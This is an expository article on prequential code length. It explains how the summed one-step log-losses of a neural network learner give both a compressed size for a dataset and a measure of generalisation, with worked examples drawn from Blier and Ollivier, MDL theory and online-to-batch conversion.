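# Prequential code length as a measure of generalisation in neural networks and a bound on dataset complexity

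## What does predicting data have to do with compressing it?

Prequential code length measures how well a learning procedure, or learner, predicts a dataset one item at a time. The learner gives each item a probability, then trains on it before moving to the next, and the code length is the sum of its losses in bits. Statisticians worked out the idea in the 1980s, and machine learning researchers now apply it to neural networks for two reasons. First, the learner has never seen the item it is predicting, so the sum reflects generalisation, meaning performance on data outside the training set. Second, the sum is the size of a compressed file from which someone with the same learner could rebuild the dataset, so it is an upper bound on the dataset's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Both uses depend on an equivalence between prediction and compression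 that goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on information theory.

### Turning probabilities into bits

A lossless code is a rule that gives every possible message its own string of binary digits, called a codeword, so that a receiver who knows the rule can recover the message exactly. The number of digits in the codeword is the message's code length. When messages are sent one after another, the receiver also has to tell where each codeword ends. Prefix codes make this possible because no codeword is the beginning of another. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the example of three symbols a, b and c with the codewords 0, 10 and 11. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, a receiver who read a 0 could not yet know whether it was an a or the first half of a c.

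Short codewords are scarce, and one can say exactly how scarce. Picture the line from 0 to 1, with every point on it written in binary. The codeword 10 claims all the points whose expansion begins 0.10, which is a quarter of the line, and in general a codeword of length L claims a stretch of length 2^(−L). In a prefix code no two stretches overlap, since an overlap would mean that one codeword began another. The stretches therefore fit side by side on a line of length 1:

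Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1, summing over all messages x.

This is Kraft's inequality. Conversely, given any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies it, one can lay the stretches along the line, longest first, and read off a prefix code with those lengths.

Any probability distribution P can be turned into a code by giving each message x a length L(x) of −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up to a whole number. Since 2^(−L(x)) is then at most P(x), these terms sum to at most 1 over all messages, which guarantees that a prefix code with those lengths exists. A message with probability 1/2 gets one bit, one with probability 1/8 gets three, and one with probability 1/1000 gets ten. Conversely, the lengths L(x) of any prefix code define probabilities 2^(−L(x)), which may add up to less than 1, so a compressor can also be used as a predictor.

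Rounding each item's code length up to a whole number of bits can waste a lot of space. An event predicted with 99% probability ideally takes 0.0145 bits, but no codeword is shorter than one bit. Grünwald avoids this waste by treating the whole sequence of n items as a single message and rounding once, which adds at most one bit to the entire file. A codebook listing every possible sequence would be far too long to write out, but arithmetic coding computes the one codeword needed without it. *Probabilistic analysis of arithmetic coding showing its robustness* (2025) credits Jorma Rissanen with introducing the method in the mid-1970s.

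Said (2004), in *Introduction to Arithmetic Coding*, encodes the message 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 3 from a source with four symbols, numbered 0 to 3, that have probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it into four pieces whose lengths are the four probabilities. Symbol 2 has the piece from 0.7 to 0.9, so the encoder keeps that piece and cuts it in the same proportions. The next symbol, 1, narrows the interval to 0.74 to 0.84. After six symbols the interval runs from 0.7426 to 0.7428. Its length, 0.0002, is the product of the six probabilities, because each step multiplies the length by the probability of the symbol that occurred. The encoder sends a number inside the interval that has a short binary expansion. Since −log₂ 0.0002 is 12.3, thirteen binary digits are enough, though for this message the eleven-digit number 0.10111110001 is also inside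 the interval. The decoder, using the same probabilities, finds that the number lies between 0.7 and 0.9, writes down a 2, and repeats the cutting to get the rest.

The eleven digits are enough only if the decoder knows where the message ends. If other data follow in the same stream, their digits could move the number out of the interval, so the encoder must send enough digits to prevent this (here, two more zeros). The thesis *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) gives an upper bound of −log₂ P(x) + 2 bits for the whole message, whatever its length, assuming arithmetic of unlimited precision.

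Nothing in the procedure requires the probabilities to stay the same from one symbol to the next. The encoder may predict each symbol from all the symbols before it, because the decoder has recovered those by then and can make the identical prediction. The probability of a sequence is the product of such predictions, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ −log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

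The left side is the length of the file, and the right side is the sum of the penalties for imperfect prediction. Each penalty is a log-loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the outcome that occurred.

### Cross-entropy loss as a file size

People who train neural network classifiers minimise this same quantity, under the name of cross-entropy loss. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, describe the situation with two people. Alice has a set of images X and their labels Y, while Bob has only the images. If the two have agreed on a model p that gives a probability to each label for a given image, Alice can send Bob all the labels in

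−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits, plus at most one bit for the whole dataset. Training software usually reports the loss as an average per item with natural logarithms, so to get the file size one divides by 0.693 and multiplies by the number of items. An average loss of 0.3 on 50,000 images comes to about 21.6 kbits (thousands of bits).

A model that has learnt nothing gives each of ten classes a probability of 1/10, so encoding each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. A useful model should need fewer bits than this uniform code. The uniform code takes 166 kbits for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and 199 kbits for MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits.

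Log-loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily than an error count does. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.001 needs about ten bits to encode it, three times as many as a uniform guess over ten classes. If the model gives the correct label a probability of zero, the code length is infinite. This happens to a classifier that is right 95% of the time but always gives its prediction a probability of 1.

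### Entropy, the floor on the average

Suppose the data come from a random source with distribution P*. The entropy of the source is the average of −log₂ P*(x) over the outcomes it produces. Shannon proved that no prefix code has an average length below the entropy, and that some code comes within one bit of it. The best code is built from P*. A code built from any other distribution Q is longer on average, and the excess is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, of P* from Q.

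Grünwald's example is a sequence of 10,000 binary digits with about four zeros for every one. A predictor that gives each digit a one-in-five chance of being a 1 needs about 0.72 bits per digit, or 7,200 bits for the sequence, while the fair-coin code needs 10,000. If the digits are drawn independently, the law of large numbers implies that a predictor with lower expected log-loss than another will almost surely eventually produce a shorter file, by a margin that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

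The minimum average code length for a label given its image is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the image is known. Blier and Ollivier point out that the saving over a code that ignores the images cannot on average exceed the mutual information between images and labels, which is H(Y) − H(Y|X). A code that compresses the labels well is therefore evidence of how much the images reveal about them.

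### Kolmogorov complexity, the floor for a single file

Entropy is a property of a source, but a dataset is a single object whose source is usually unknown, if it has one at all. Kolmogorov complexity is defined for the object itself, without reference to a source. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) gives the standard definition. For a universal computer U, which can run any program, K(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that each encodes its own length, so that they form a prefix code. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. For an image dataset with images X and labels Y, the natural measure of the labels' complexity is K(Y|X).

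A string that repeats 0001 2,500 times has 10,000 digits but tiny complexity, since a one-line loop prints it. The first 10,000 digits of π look patternless, but they also have low complexity because a short program computes them. A sequence of fair coin tosses almost certainly can't be compressed much. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all bit strings of a given length can have descriptions more than k bits shorter than themselves. The chance of compressing a run of coin tosses by more than 20 bits is therefore below one in a million, whatever the compressor.

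The definition depends on the choice of programming language, but only up to a constant. One can write an interpreter for language A in language B, so the shortest program for x in B is never longer than the shortest in A plus the interpreter, whose length does not depend on x. The constant hardly matters for a long dataset, but Grünwald warns that this result is of little use for a short one.

No program can compute K for every input. If one could, a short program could use it to check all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above one million bits. That program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Any compressor gives an upper bound on K, though, because a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the data, and the shortest such program cannot be longer. A better compressor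 improves the bound, but no general method can prove that a given bound is the lowest possible.

A measure of compression has to account for the decompressor, because once the data are known, one can always devise a code that sends them as the single digit 1 and has no codeword for anything else. That message is short only because the decoder already contains the dataset. For a fair measure, the code must be fixed before seeing the data, or the length of its description must be added to the length of the message.

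### The minimum description length principle

Rissanen built a theory of statistical inference on this idea in 1978. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, as *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarises it, holds that the best explanation of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest description of it. K cannot be computed, so practitioners use less expressive ways of describing data, for which they can compute the description length.

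The oldest of these is the two-part code. The sender first transmits a hypothesis H, at a cost of L(H) bits, and then the data encoded with its help, at a cost of L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H) bits. The best hypothesis minimises the sum

L(H) + L(D|H).

Grünwald illustrates this with points on a graph. A polynomial of degree at most n − 1 can pass through any n points with distinct horizontal positions, which makes the second term very small, but the sender must first transmit n coefficients. A straight line takes very few bits to send but leaves large errors to encode. The curve that gives the shortest total code usually lies between these two, and it also tends to predict new points better than either.

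Memorising labels does not shorten the code under this scheme. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, can reach 100% training accuracy on randomly assigned labels. Blier and Ollivier show, by the same counting argument as for coin tosses, that with probability at least 1 − 2^(−δ) no code can send n random labels from ten classes in fewer than n log₂ 10 − δ − 1 bits. The first term must therefore grow by about as many bits as such a network saves in the second.

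The difficulty with L(H) is that theory fixes the code for the data given a hypothesis but leaves the code for hypotheses largely open, and a hypothesis that is long under one code may be short under another. The obvious code for a neural network, which stores each weight as a 32-bit number, works badly. For a network with one million weights, Alice must send 32 Mbits (millions of bits) before she sends a single label, about 200 times the 166 kbits she needs to list the CIFAR-10 training labels outright.

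Cheaper weights narrow the gap without closing it. In small, well-behaved statistical models a parameter deserves only about ½ log₂ n bits, because n observations cannot pin it down any more finely than that. With 50,000 images this is 7.8 bits, so a million weights would still cost 47 times as much as the list, and the formula holds in general only when there are far fewer parameters than data, which is the reverse of the usual situation in deep learning. Blier and Ollivier also collected results from engineers who prune and round the weights of trained networks to fit them onto small devices. These are the figures for CIFAR-10, counting the weights alone:

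| Way of sending the network | Bits for the weights | Relative to the plain label list | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits per weight | over 428 Mbits | over 2,500 times | 92.9% |
| Pruned and rounded weights | over 14 Mbits | over 83 times | 93.3% |
| Training restricted to 2,900 random directions | 92.8 kbits | 0.56 times | 70% |

Only the restricted network falls below the threshold, and its accuracy is more than twenty points lower as a result. The 92.8 kbits also exclude the bits needed to encode the labels using the network.

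A network with 93% accuracy has learned something about the labels, since blind guessing would get 10% of new images right. These sums give it a longer code than a bare list of the labels because they encode it as a file of raw weights, which is very wasteful. The same model can be written down in many ways, and it is good in the MDL sense if at least one short encoding exists.

The sender doesn't need to transmit any weights if the receiver fits the same model as the sender to the data that have already arrived. Philip Dawid and Rissanen developed this construction independently, and both published it in 1984. In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid proposed the prequential approach to statistics, which assesses a method by comparing its one-step-ahead forecasts with what then happens. The name is a contraction of "predictive sequential", as Dawid explains in *Prequential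 Analysis*. Grünwald and de Rooij (2018), in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, note that Dawid meant the construction as a strategy for forecasting and Rissanen as a code, which some authors call the predictive MDL code.

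## How is the prequential code length of a neural network computed?

To send a dataset with a prequential code, a sender and a receiver first agree on a learner, T. This means everything that determines how past data become predictions: the network's architecture, its initial weights, the optimiser and its settings, the random seed and the rule for when to stop training. If only the labels need sending, the receiver also has the inputs from the start, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) specify in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* The two parties then go through the items in order and do the same three things for each one:

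1. Both use their current predictor to work out a probability for every value the next item could have.
2. The sender encodes the actual value with those probabilities and transmits it, and the receiver decodes it.
3. Both update their copy of the predictor on that item, in exactly the same way.

Each item adds its log-loss to the file, so the total is

L_preq(D;T) = Σ −log₂ p(item i | items before i), summing over i = 1, …, n.

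The sender's and receiver's copies of the network must stay identical throughout. Training usually involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches, so Blier and Ollivier have the sender and receiver agree on a random seed that fixes them all. In a real transmission, even a rounding difference between the two computers could cause the rest of the file to be decoded wrongly, because the receiver would divide the arithmetic coder's interval at slightly different points. Researchers who only want the code length avoid this problem because they don't need a receiver and can run the learner once and add up the losses.

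The formula does not specify how the learner updates. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that adjusts its weights after each new label, then goes on to the next. Blier and Ollivier allow the learner to retrain on everything the receiver has decoded so far. Both methods are valid because each prediction depends only on the inputs and earlier labels. They generally give different code lengths for the same architecture, so a prequential code length depends on the whole training procedure, not just the architecture.

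### Eight coin flips by hand

One of the simplest learners is Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. It gives heads the probability

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2).

Suppose the flips are H H H T H H H H. The calculation runs as follows:

| Flip | Outcome | Heads among earlier flips | Probability given to the outcome | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
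| 2 | H | 1 of 1 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 3 | H | 2 of 2 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 4 | T | 3 of 3 | 1/5 | 2.32 |
| 5 | H | 3 of 4 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 6 | H | 4 of 5 | 5/7 | 0.49 |
| 7 | H | 5 of 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 8 | H | 6 of 7 | 7/9 | 0.36 |

The eight probabilities multiply to 1/72, so the code takes log₂ 72 = 6.17 bits. Listing the flips one by one takes 8 bits. More than a third of the 6.17 bits encode the single tail, which came when the learner had seen only heads.

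Someone who knew in advance that seven of the eight flips would be heads could use a probability of 7/8 for heads throughout and encode the flips in 4.35 bits, the hindsight code length. The 4.35 bits don't include the number 7/8, which the receiver needs to decode the flips. The prequential code can be decoded without knowing this number in advance, but it is 1.82 bits longer. This difference is the prequential regret, which some researchers use to estimate how much a trained network has learned.

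Compression is not guaranteed. Any sequence of four heads and four tails has probability 1/630 under Laplace's rule and takes 9.30 bits to encode, 1.30 more than the plain listing. The code is longer because the learner allows for a biased coin, which doesn't shorten the code when the flips are evenly split.

The added 1 and 2 in the rule keep the losses finite. A learner that used the raw frequency of heads would give tails a probability of zero after three heads in a row, so its loss would be infinite if tails came next. Yang and colleagues mention the same remedy for classical codes, adding a small count to every class before the data begin.

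Unlike the total from Laplace's rule for coin flips, a neural network's code length generally depends on the order of the data, because the examples the network sees early affect how it predicts later ones. The two parties must therefore also agree on the order. *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) shuffles each dataset once and then keeps the order fixed.

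### Retraining in blocks

Retraining a network from scratch after every label would mean training about 50,000 networks for CIFAR-10. Researchers avoid this with a block-wise code, in which the learner retrains only at a few chosen dataset sizes t₁ < t₂ < … and encodes everything up to the next size with the latest network. If there are C classes, and p_s is the network trained on the first t_s items, the code length is

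L_preq = t₁ log₂ C + Σ −log₂ p_s(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where the sum runs over all items after the first t₁, and s is the latest retraining point before item i. (The formula in Blier and Ollivier's main text starts the sum one block too early and so counts almost all of the first block twice. The algorithm in their appendix is correct.)

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the first t₁ labels with the uniform code, which the sender uses because no network has been trained yet. An untrained network would do about as well, since its predictions are usually close to uniform. A network trained to convergence on a few images can do much worse, because it may be very confident in wrong predictions.

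For CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier chose sizes that double each time: 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 40,960. The steps are:

1. The sender transmits the first 10 labels with the uniform code, at a cost of 33 bits.
2. Both parties train a network on those 10 images and labels, and the sender uses it to encode labels 11 to 20.
3. Both start again with a fresh network, train it on the first 20, and the sender encodes labels 21 to 40.
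4. They continue in this way until the thirteenth network, trained on 40,960 images, encodes the remaining 9,040 labels.

Doubling the size of the training set at each step makes the procedure computationally feasible. The thirteen training sets contain 81,910 images in total, so one pass over each of them takes less than twice the work of one pass over CIFAR-10. If the network were retrained after every label, one pass over each training set would process 1.25 billion images, 25,000 times the size of the dataset.

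This saving usually makes the code longer. For example, the network that predicts label number 20,480 has seen only half of the preceding labels, and a network trained on all of them would probably have predicted it better. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), like much of the literature, calls the block-wise sum an approximation to the exact prequential code length. The sum does approximate the total for a learner that retrains after every item, but it is also the exact prequential code length of a learner that updates only between blocks, because the receiver can follow the same schedule and decode every label.

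For this to be true, training must not use any information that the receiver lacks. Blier and Ollivier let the learner train in any way on the labels already sent, provided that it has an explicit stopping rule. A common rule is to stop when the loss on held-out data begins to rise, which works if those data come from earlier blocks. If they come from the block that the sender is about to encode, the sender must also transmit the stopping time. Bornschein and colleagues follow the same principle when they tune how confident their networks' predictions should be, using a tenth of the labels already sent, which they set aside at each stage.

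Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, later applied the method to small classifiers that test how easily linguistic properties can be read from a larger network's internal representations. Yang and colleagues use 40 blocks of steadily growing size and begin each round of training from the weights of the previous network. This saves computing time but can harm the result. On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, Bornschein and colleagues found that networks they retrained from scratch at each stage reached clearly better test accuracy than networks they kept updating.

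### Reading the code length from a training log

One can often get the prequential code length of a language model without extra training. Language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, and developers commonly pretrain them in a single pass over a very large body of text. In *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024) give a proof, credited to Jack Rae, that such a run already amounts to lossless compression of the text.

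The sender and receiver start with the same initial weights. For each batch of B tokens, the sender calculates the model's probability for every token given the tokens before it, and encodes the batch with those probabilities. The sender then computes the average loss on the batch and updates the weights. The receiver decodes the tokens one at a time, since each prediction depends on the tokens that come before. With the complete batch in hand, the receiver can compute the same loss and make the same update. If L_t is the average loss on batch t in bits, the compressed text takes

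Σ B × L_t bits,

plus the length of the training program.

Training software normally records L_t at every step. As Finzi and colleagues point out, it computes the loss on each batch before the model trains on that batch, so the recorded losses are effectively test losses, as long as the text does not repeat. The sum of these losses is the area under the training loss curve, as Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Requential Coding*.

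Suppose a model trains once on a billion tokens, and its logged loss averages 3.5 nats per token over the whole run, which is 5.05 bits. The text then compresses to about 5.05 billion bits, or 631 megabytes, compared with 15.6 billion bits under a uniform code over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The average must include the high losses from the beginning of training, because the receiver has to decode those tokens too. Using only the final loss would underestimate the code length. Any term the software adds to the loss, such as a penalty on large weights, must be subtracted before summing.

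The same calculation doesn't work for a second pass over the text. The receiver already has the whole text after the first pass, so adding the losses from the second would count the text twice. The second set of losses can't replace the first either, because it comes from a model that has already trained on the tokens it is predicting, and the receiver could build that model only after decoding them.

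In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained language models on sequences from an artificial random source in which each token depends only on the one before it, so they could calculate the source's entropy per token exactly. The models went through a training set of only two million tokens repeatedly, and in every run the training loss fell far below the entropy. No lossless code can average fewer nats per token than the entropy, so the losses from those later passes cannot be code lengths. The loss on fresh sequences from the same source reached a minimum and then rose. For an otherwise identical model trained on abundant data, it rose by at most 0.004 nats after its minimum.

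The problem also occurs outside artificial data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training Olmo3-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, repeatedly on a small specialised dataset. With more passes through the data, the training loss approached zero while the loss on held-out data rose substantially. Anyone who read the late training losses as a file size would wrongly conclude that the dataset contained almost no information.

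The logged training loss sometimes drops sharply at the start of each epoch, then climbs gradually until the next. Liu and Ma (2024) report this pattern in *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, where they trained two small versions of the language model BERT. They attribute it partly to the way the Adam optimiser adjusts its step sizes. Shuffling also contributes, because some examples from the end of one epoch come up again almost immediately in the next. The drop is therefore a useful sign that the data have started to repeat, but its size is not a reliable measure of how much the model has memorised.

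In a block-wise code, the sender and receiver can still train on the labels already sent for as many epochs as they like before moving on to the next block. These passes take computing time but don't add to the code length, which includes only the losses on items the learner has not yet trained on.

Gu and colleagues' own experiments show how easy it is to confuse the two settings. They trained their models on the same examples for many steps and added up the loss on a separate set of examples. They argue that this sum can still be viewed as a description length, but concede that the argument is not entirely rigorous. The separate examples are new to the model, but a receiver could use the model to decode them only if the receiver already had the training set, and the sum does not include the bits needed to send that set.

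### Blier and Ollivier's comparison of codes

Blier and Ollivier introduced the block-wise code to deep learning in 2018. They were comparing ways of encoding a network to see whether any could give a code shorter than a plain list of the labels while still predicting well. The main alternative to the prequential code was the variational code, which Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp had brought to neural networks in 1993.

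The variational code improves on the two-part code by sending the weights only as precisely as the predictions require. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a probability distribution α over weights. The sender then trains a second distribution, β, whose spread shows how much each weight can vary without doing harm, and draws a set of weights from it at random. Sending a particular set of weights θ costs −log₂ α(θ) bits. After decoding everything, though, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used to make the draw, and those bits can carry another message. This refund is worth −log₂ β(θ) bits. On average the net cost of the weights is the relative entropy KL(β‖α), and the full code length is

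KL(β‖α) + the average log-loss of the labels under weights drawn from β.

A weight that can vary widely without affecting the predictions costs very little to send, while one that must be exact costs a lot.

For each code, Blier and Ollivier report the network and settings that gave the shortest total:

| Code | MNIST labels | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 labels | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
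| Uniform | 199 kbits | 10% | 166 kbits | 10% |
| Variational | 22.2 or 24.1 kbits | 98.2% or 95.5% | 89.0 kbits | 66.5% or 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 kbits | 99.5% | 45.3 kbits | 93.3% |

The double entries come from the original paper, whose main table gives 22.2 kbits for the variational code on MNIST, while the text and a later table give 24.1 kbits. The accuracies differ in the same way, and Blier and Ollivier do not explain why. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison, since both figures are more than five times the prequential code length.

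The prequential code used an average of 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.91 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.32 for a uniform guess. The CIFAR-10 total is less than a three-hundredth of the 14 Mbits needed just to store a pruned network of the same accuracy. The prequential total excludes the bits needed to describe the learner, but the sender can specify a standard architecture and a few settings in far fewer bits than millions of trained weights.

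The shortest code on CIFAR-10 came from a network with 13 convolutional layers. Blier and Ollivier trained it in two ways, and the one that gave the shorter code used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. The variational code was shortest with much smaller networks, which partly explains its low accuracy on CIFAR-10.

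Classical theory predicts that the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes have nearly the same length under the strong assumptions behind the figure of ½ log₂ n bits per parameter. Deep networks do not usually satisfy those assumptions. Blier and Ollivier could not say why the variational code did so badly, even though its training directly minimises its code length. The optimisation may have been imperfect, or the distributions they used for β, which treat every weight as independent, may have been too crude. Another possibility is that the ideal Bayesian code, which the variational code approximates from above, is itself long for these networks. They doubt that the choice of α was the cause, because several choices gave similar results.

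By training continuously and replaying earlier examples, Bornschein and colleagues have since reduced the code length of the CIFAR-10 labels to 22.1 thousand natural units (nats), or about 32 kbits. Their table lists Blier and Ollivier's earlier result as 31.4 thousand nats, which is the same as 45.3 kbits, so comparing code lengths across papers requires checking whether each paper uses bits or nats.

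## Why does the sum of one-step losses measure generalisation, and at what training size?

Every loss in a prequential code is a kind of test loss, because the model has not yet trained on the item it predicts. An ordinary test loss measures how well one finished model predicts many new items, whereas a prequential code adds up the losses of a succession of models, each tested on the next item or block of items. The total therefore depends on how well the learner generalises at every training size below n.

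### The area under the learning curve

Suppose the items come independently from one source P*. Write p_k for the model that the learner produces from the first k items, and R(p_k) for its true loss, meaning its average log-loss on a fresh item from P*. Item k + 1 is a fresh item for p_k, since it played no part in the training. Whatever p_k turns out to be, its expected loss on item k + 1 is exactly R(p_k). Averaging R(p_k) over all the datasets that P* could produce gives ℓ(k), the learning curve, which is the expected loss on the next unseen item as a function of the number of items already seen. The expected code length is the sum of its first n values:

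E[L_preq] = ℓ(0) + ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(n − 1).

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, plot the one-step loss against training size and describe the code length as the area under the curve. The area is smaller if the learner ends with a lower loss or reaches the same loss sooner. They link fast learning to simplicity because a simple model needs fewer examples to generalise.

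The derivation assumes that the examples are independent. If a photograph occurs twice in a dataset, the network may have memorised its label by the second time, so a small loss there may reflect memorisation rather than generalisation. In a time series whose source changes, each term still measures how well the network predicts unseen data, but the average of past losses need not match the loss on later data.

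### The training size behind the average

Dividing the total code length by n gives the mean height of the learning curve. Blier and Ollivier's 0.91 bits per label on CIFAR-10 is therefore an average over networks trained on different numbers of images, not the loss of a network trained on all 50,000. The network that encoded a label had trained on about 18,600 images on average. If they had retrained after every label, this average would have been just under 25,000.

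The gap between the mean loss and the final loss depends on the shape of the learning curve. Suppose the loss is a fixed floor plus an excess proportional to k^(−a), with a between 0 and 1. The sum of k^(−a) up to n is roughly n^(1−a)/(1 − a), so the mean excess is 1/(1 − a) times the excess at n. With a = 1/2, the mean excess is twice the final excess, so it equals the excess after training on n/4 items. If the excess falls as 1/k, as in many small statistical models, the mean matches the loss at an even smaller training size, about 4,400 items when n is 50,000.

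### Online-to-batch conversion

One particular model has an expected loss exactly equal to the expected code length per item. Pick a whole number k from 0 to n − 1 at random, with equal chances, and stop training after k items. The expected loss of the resulting model is

(1/n) × [ℓ(0) + ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(n − 1)] = E[L_preq] / n.

Researchers call this step online-to-batch conversion, because it turns a result about a stream of predictions into a result about a single predictor for new data. It is a standard tool in stochastic optimisation. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2026) explains that choosing a random point in the run gives the best possible worst-case guarantee for many problems in this field.

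The equation concerns an average over datasets, and a researcher usually has only one. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, prove that a single run is usually enough. If no single loss can exceed B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

mean true loss of p₀, …, p₍ₙ₋₁₎ ≤ L_preq/n + B √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

Log-loss has no upper limit, so the bound applies only to a learner that keeps its probabilities above a fixed positive minimum. If that minimum is 0.001, B is 9.97 bits, and for 50,000 labels at 95% confidence the extra term is 0.11 bits. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it can be useful for very large networks.

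Instead of choosing one model at random, we can average the probabilities that all the models predict. Log-loss is convex in the predicted probability, so the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the models' average loss. This guarantee doesn't cover averaging the networks' weights, because the loss is not convex in the weights. For non-convex losses such as the error count, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use the fact that the best model is no worse than the average. To find a good model, they score each one on all the items that came after it and add a penalty that grows as fewer such items remain.

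Bhaskara and colleagues show that favouring models with a low loss on their single next item can improve on a uniform random choice when the loss estimates are independent. In a sequential run, however, each model depends on the earlier observations. They construct a counterexample for that setting, which shows that no rule does at least as well as the uniform choice in every case and better in some.

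### The final model

Neither the code length nor the average used by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues includes the loss of p_n, the model trained on all n items, which is usually the one people want to use. The dataset has no items left for p_n to predict, so resetting the network to random weights after the last item would not change the code length.

More data usually help, so the final model is usually better than the average one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* guarantees that the final model is no worse than average if the learner is population-monotonic, meaning that no update raises its expected true loss. The learning curve then never rises, so ℓ(n) is at most E[L_preq]/n. The proof attributes this inequality to online-to-batch conversion, but the conversion applies only to a randomly chosen model, and the monotonicity assumption is needed to extend the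 result to the final one. Learning rates large enough to cause oscillation can break the condition, as can training long after held-out loss has begun to rise.

In convex problems, changing the algorithm can give a guarantee for the last model. *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration* (2019) presents a method that computes each gradient at the running average of the learner's outputs instead of at the latest output. The loss at those averages then converges to the minimum. The standard conversion does not guarantee this for individual models. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) traces the averaging method to Nesterov and Shikhman (2015). The result does not carry over to ordinary neural network training, which is not convex.

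### When learning curves cross

Even if both learners improve steadily, the one with the shorter code may have the worse final model. Suppose learner A loses 0.2 + 1/k bits on item k, while learner B loses 0.1 + 10/k. B starts with a much higher loss, but its loss falls towards 0.1 bits while A's falls towards 0.2. The losses are equal at item 90, and B predicts better on every later item. After n items, the code lengths are 0.2n + H(n) for A and 0.1n + 10 H(n) for B, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. B's code is shorter only when n exceeds 90 H(n), which first happens at n = 633, so from item 91 to item 632 A has the shorter code even though B predicts better.

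| Items | A: loss on latest item | B: loss on latest item | A: total code | B: total code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 23.1 bits | 59.8 bits |
| 300 | 0.203 | 0.133 | 66.3 bits | 92.8 bits |
| 633 | 0.202 | 0.116 | 133.6 bits | 133.6 bits |
| 2,000 | 0.201 | 0.105 | 408.2 bits | 281.8 bits |

At 300 items, B's loss is a third lower than A's, but its code is 26.5 bits longer. The gap peaked at 36.7 bits at item 90 and now shrinks by less than a tenth of a bit with each new item. In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) named this delay the catch-up phenomenon, in which a model that already predicts better than another still has the longer total code because of its higher losses on early items.

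In one example, two models predict the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time, the first using the previous character and the second using the previous two. The second model has many more probabilities to learn, so it predicts worse over roughly the first 100,000 characters, and its code grows about 40,000 bits longer than the first model's. It then predicts better, but its total code does not become the shorter one until about character 310,000. Between those two points it saves 40,000 bits relative to the first model, yet choosing by total code length would still favour the first. A code that switches from one model to the other partway through can avoid most of this loss.

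### Marginal likelihood and cross-validation

For a Bayesian learner, the prequential code length is a familiar quantity under another name. A Bayesian model has a prior, which is a probability distribution over its parameters w, and a formula for the probability of the data given w. Its marginal likelihood is the probability of the whole dataset, averaged over the prior:

p(D) = ∫ p(D|w) p(w) dw.

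By the chain rule of probability, p(D) is also the product of the model's one-step predictions, each of which it makes with its posterior, the prior updated on the earlier items. The marginal likelihood therefore gives the prequential code length directly:

−log₂ p(D) = L_preq.

Laplace's rule for coin flips is the Bayesian prediction for a uniform prior over w, the coin's probability of heads. Seven heads and one tail in a given order have probability w⁷(1 − w). Integrating this over w from 0 to 1 gives 1/8 − 1/9 = 1/72, which is also the product of the rule's eight predictions for those flips.

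A network trained by gradient descent doesn't generally update its predictions as a Bayesian model would, but Blier and Ollivier point out that its one-step predictions still multiply to a probability for the complete set of labels. Its prequential code length is therefore the counterpart of a marginal likelihood, and much of what statisticians have written about marginal likelihoods also applies to prequential code lengths.

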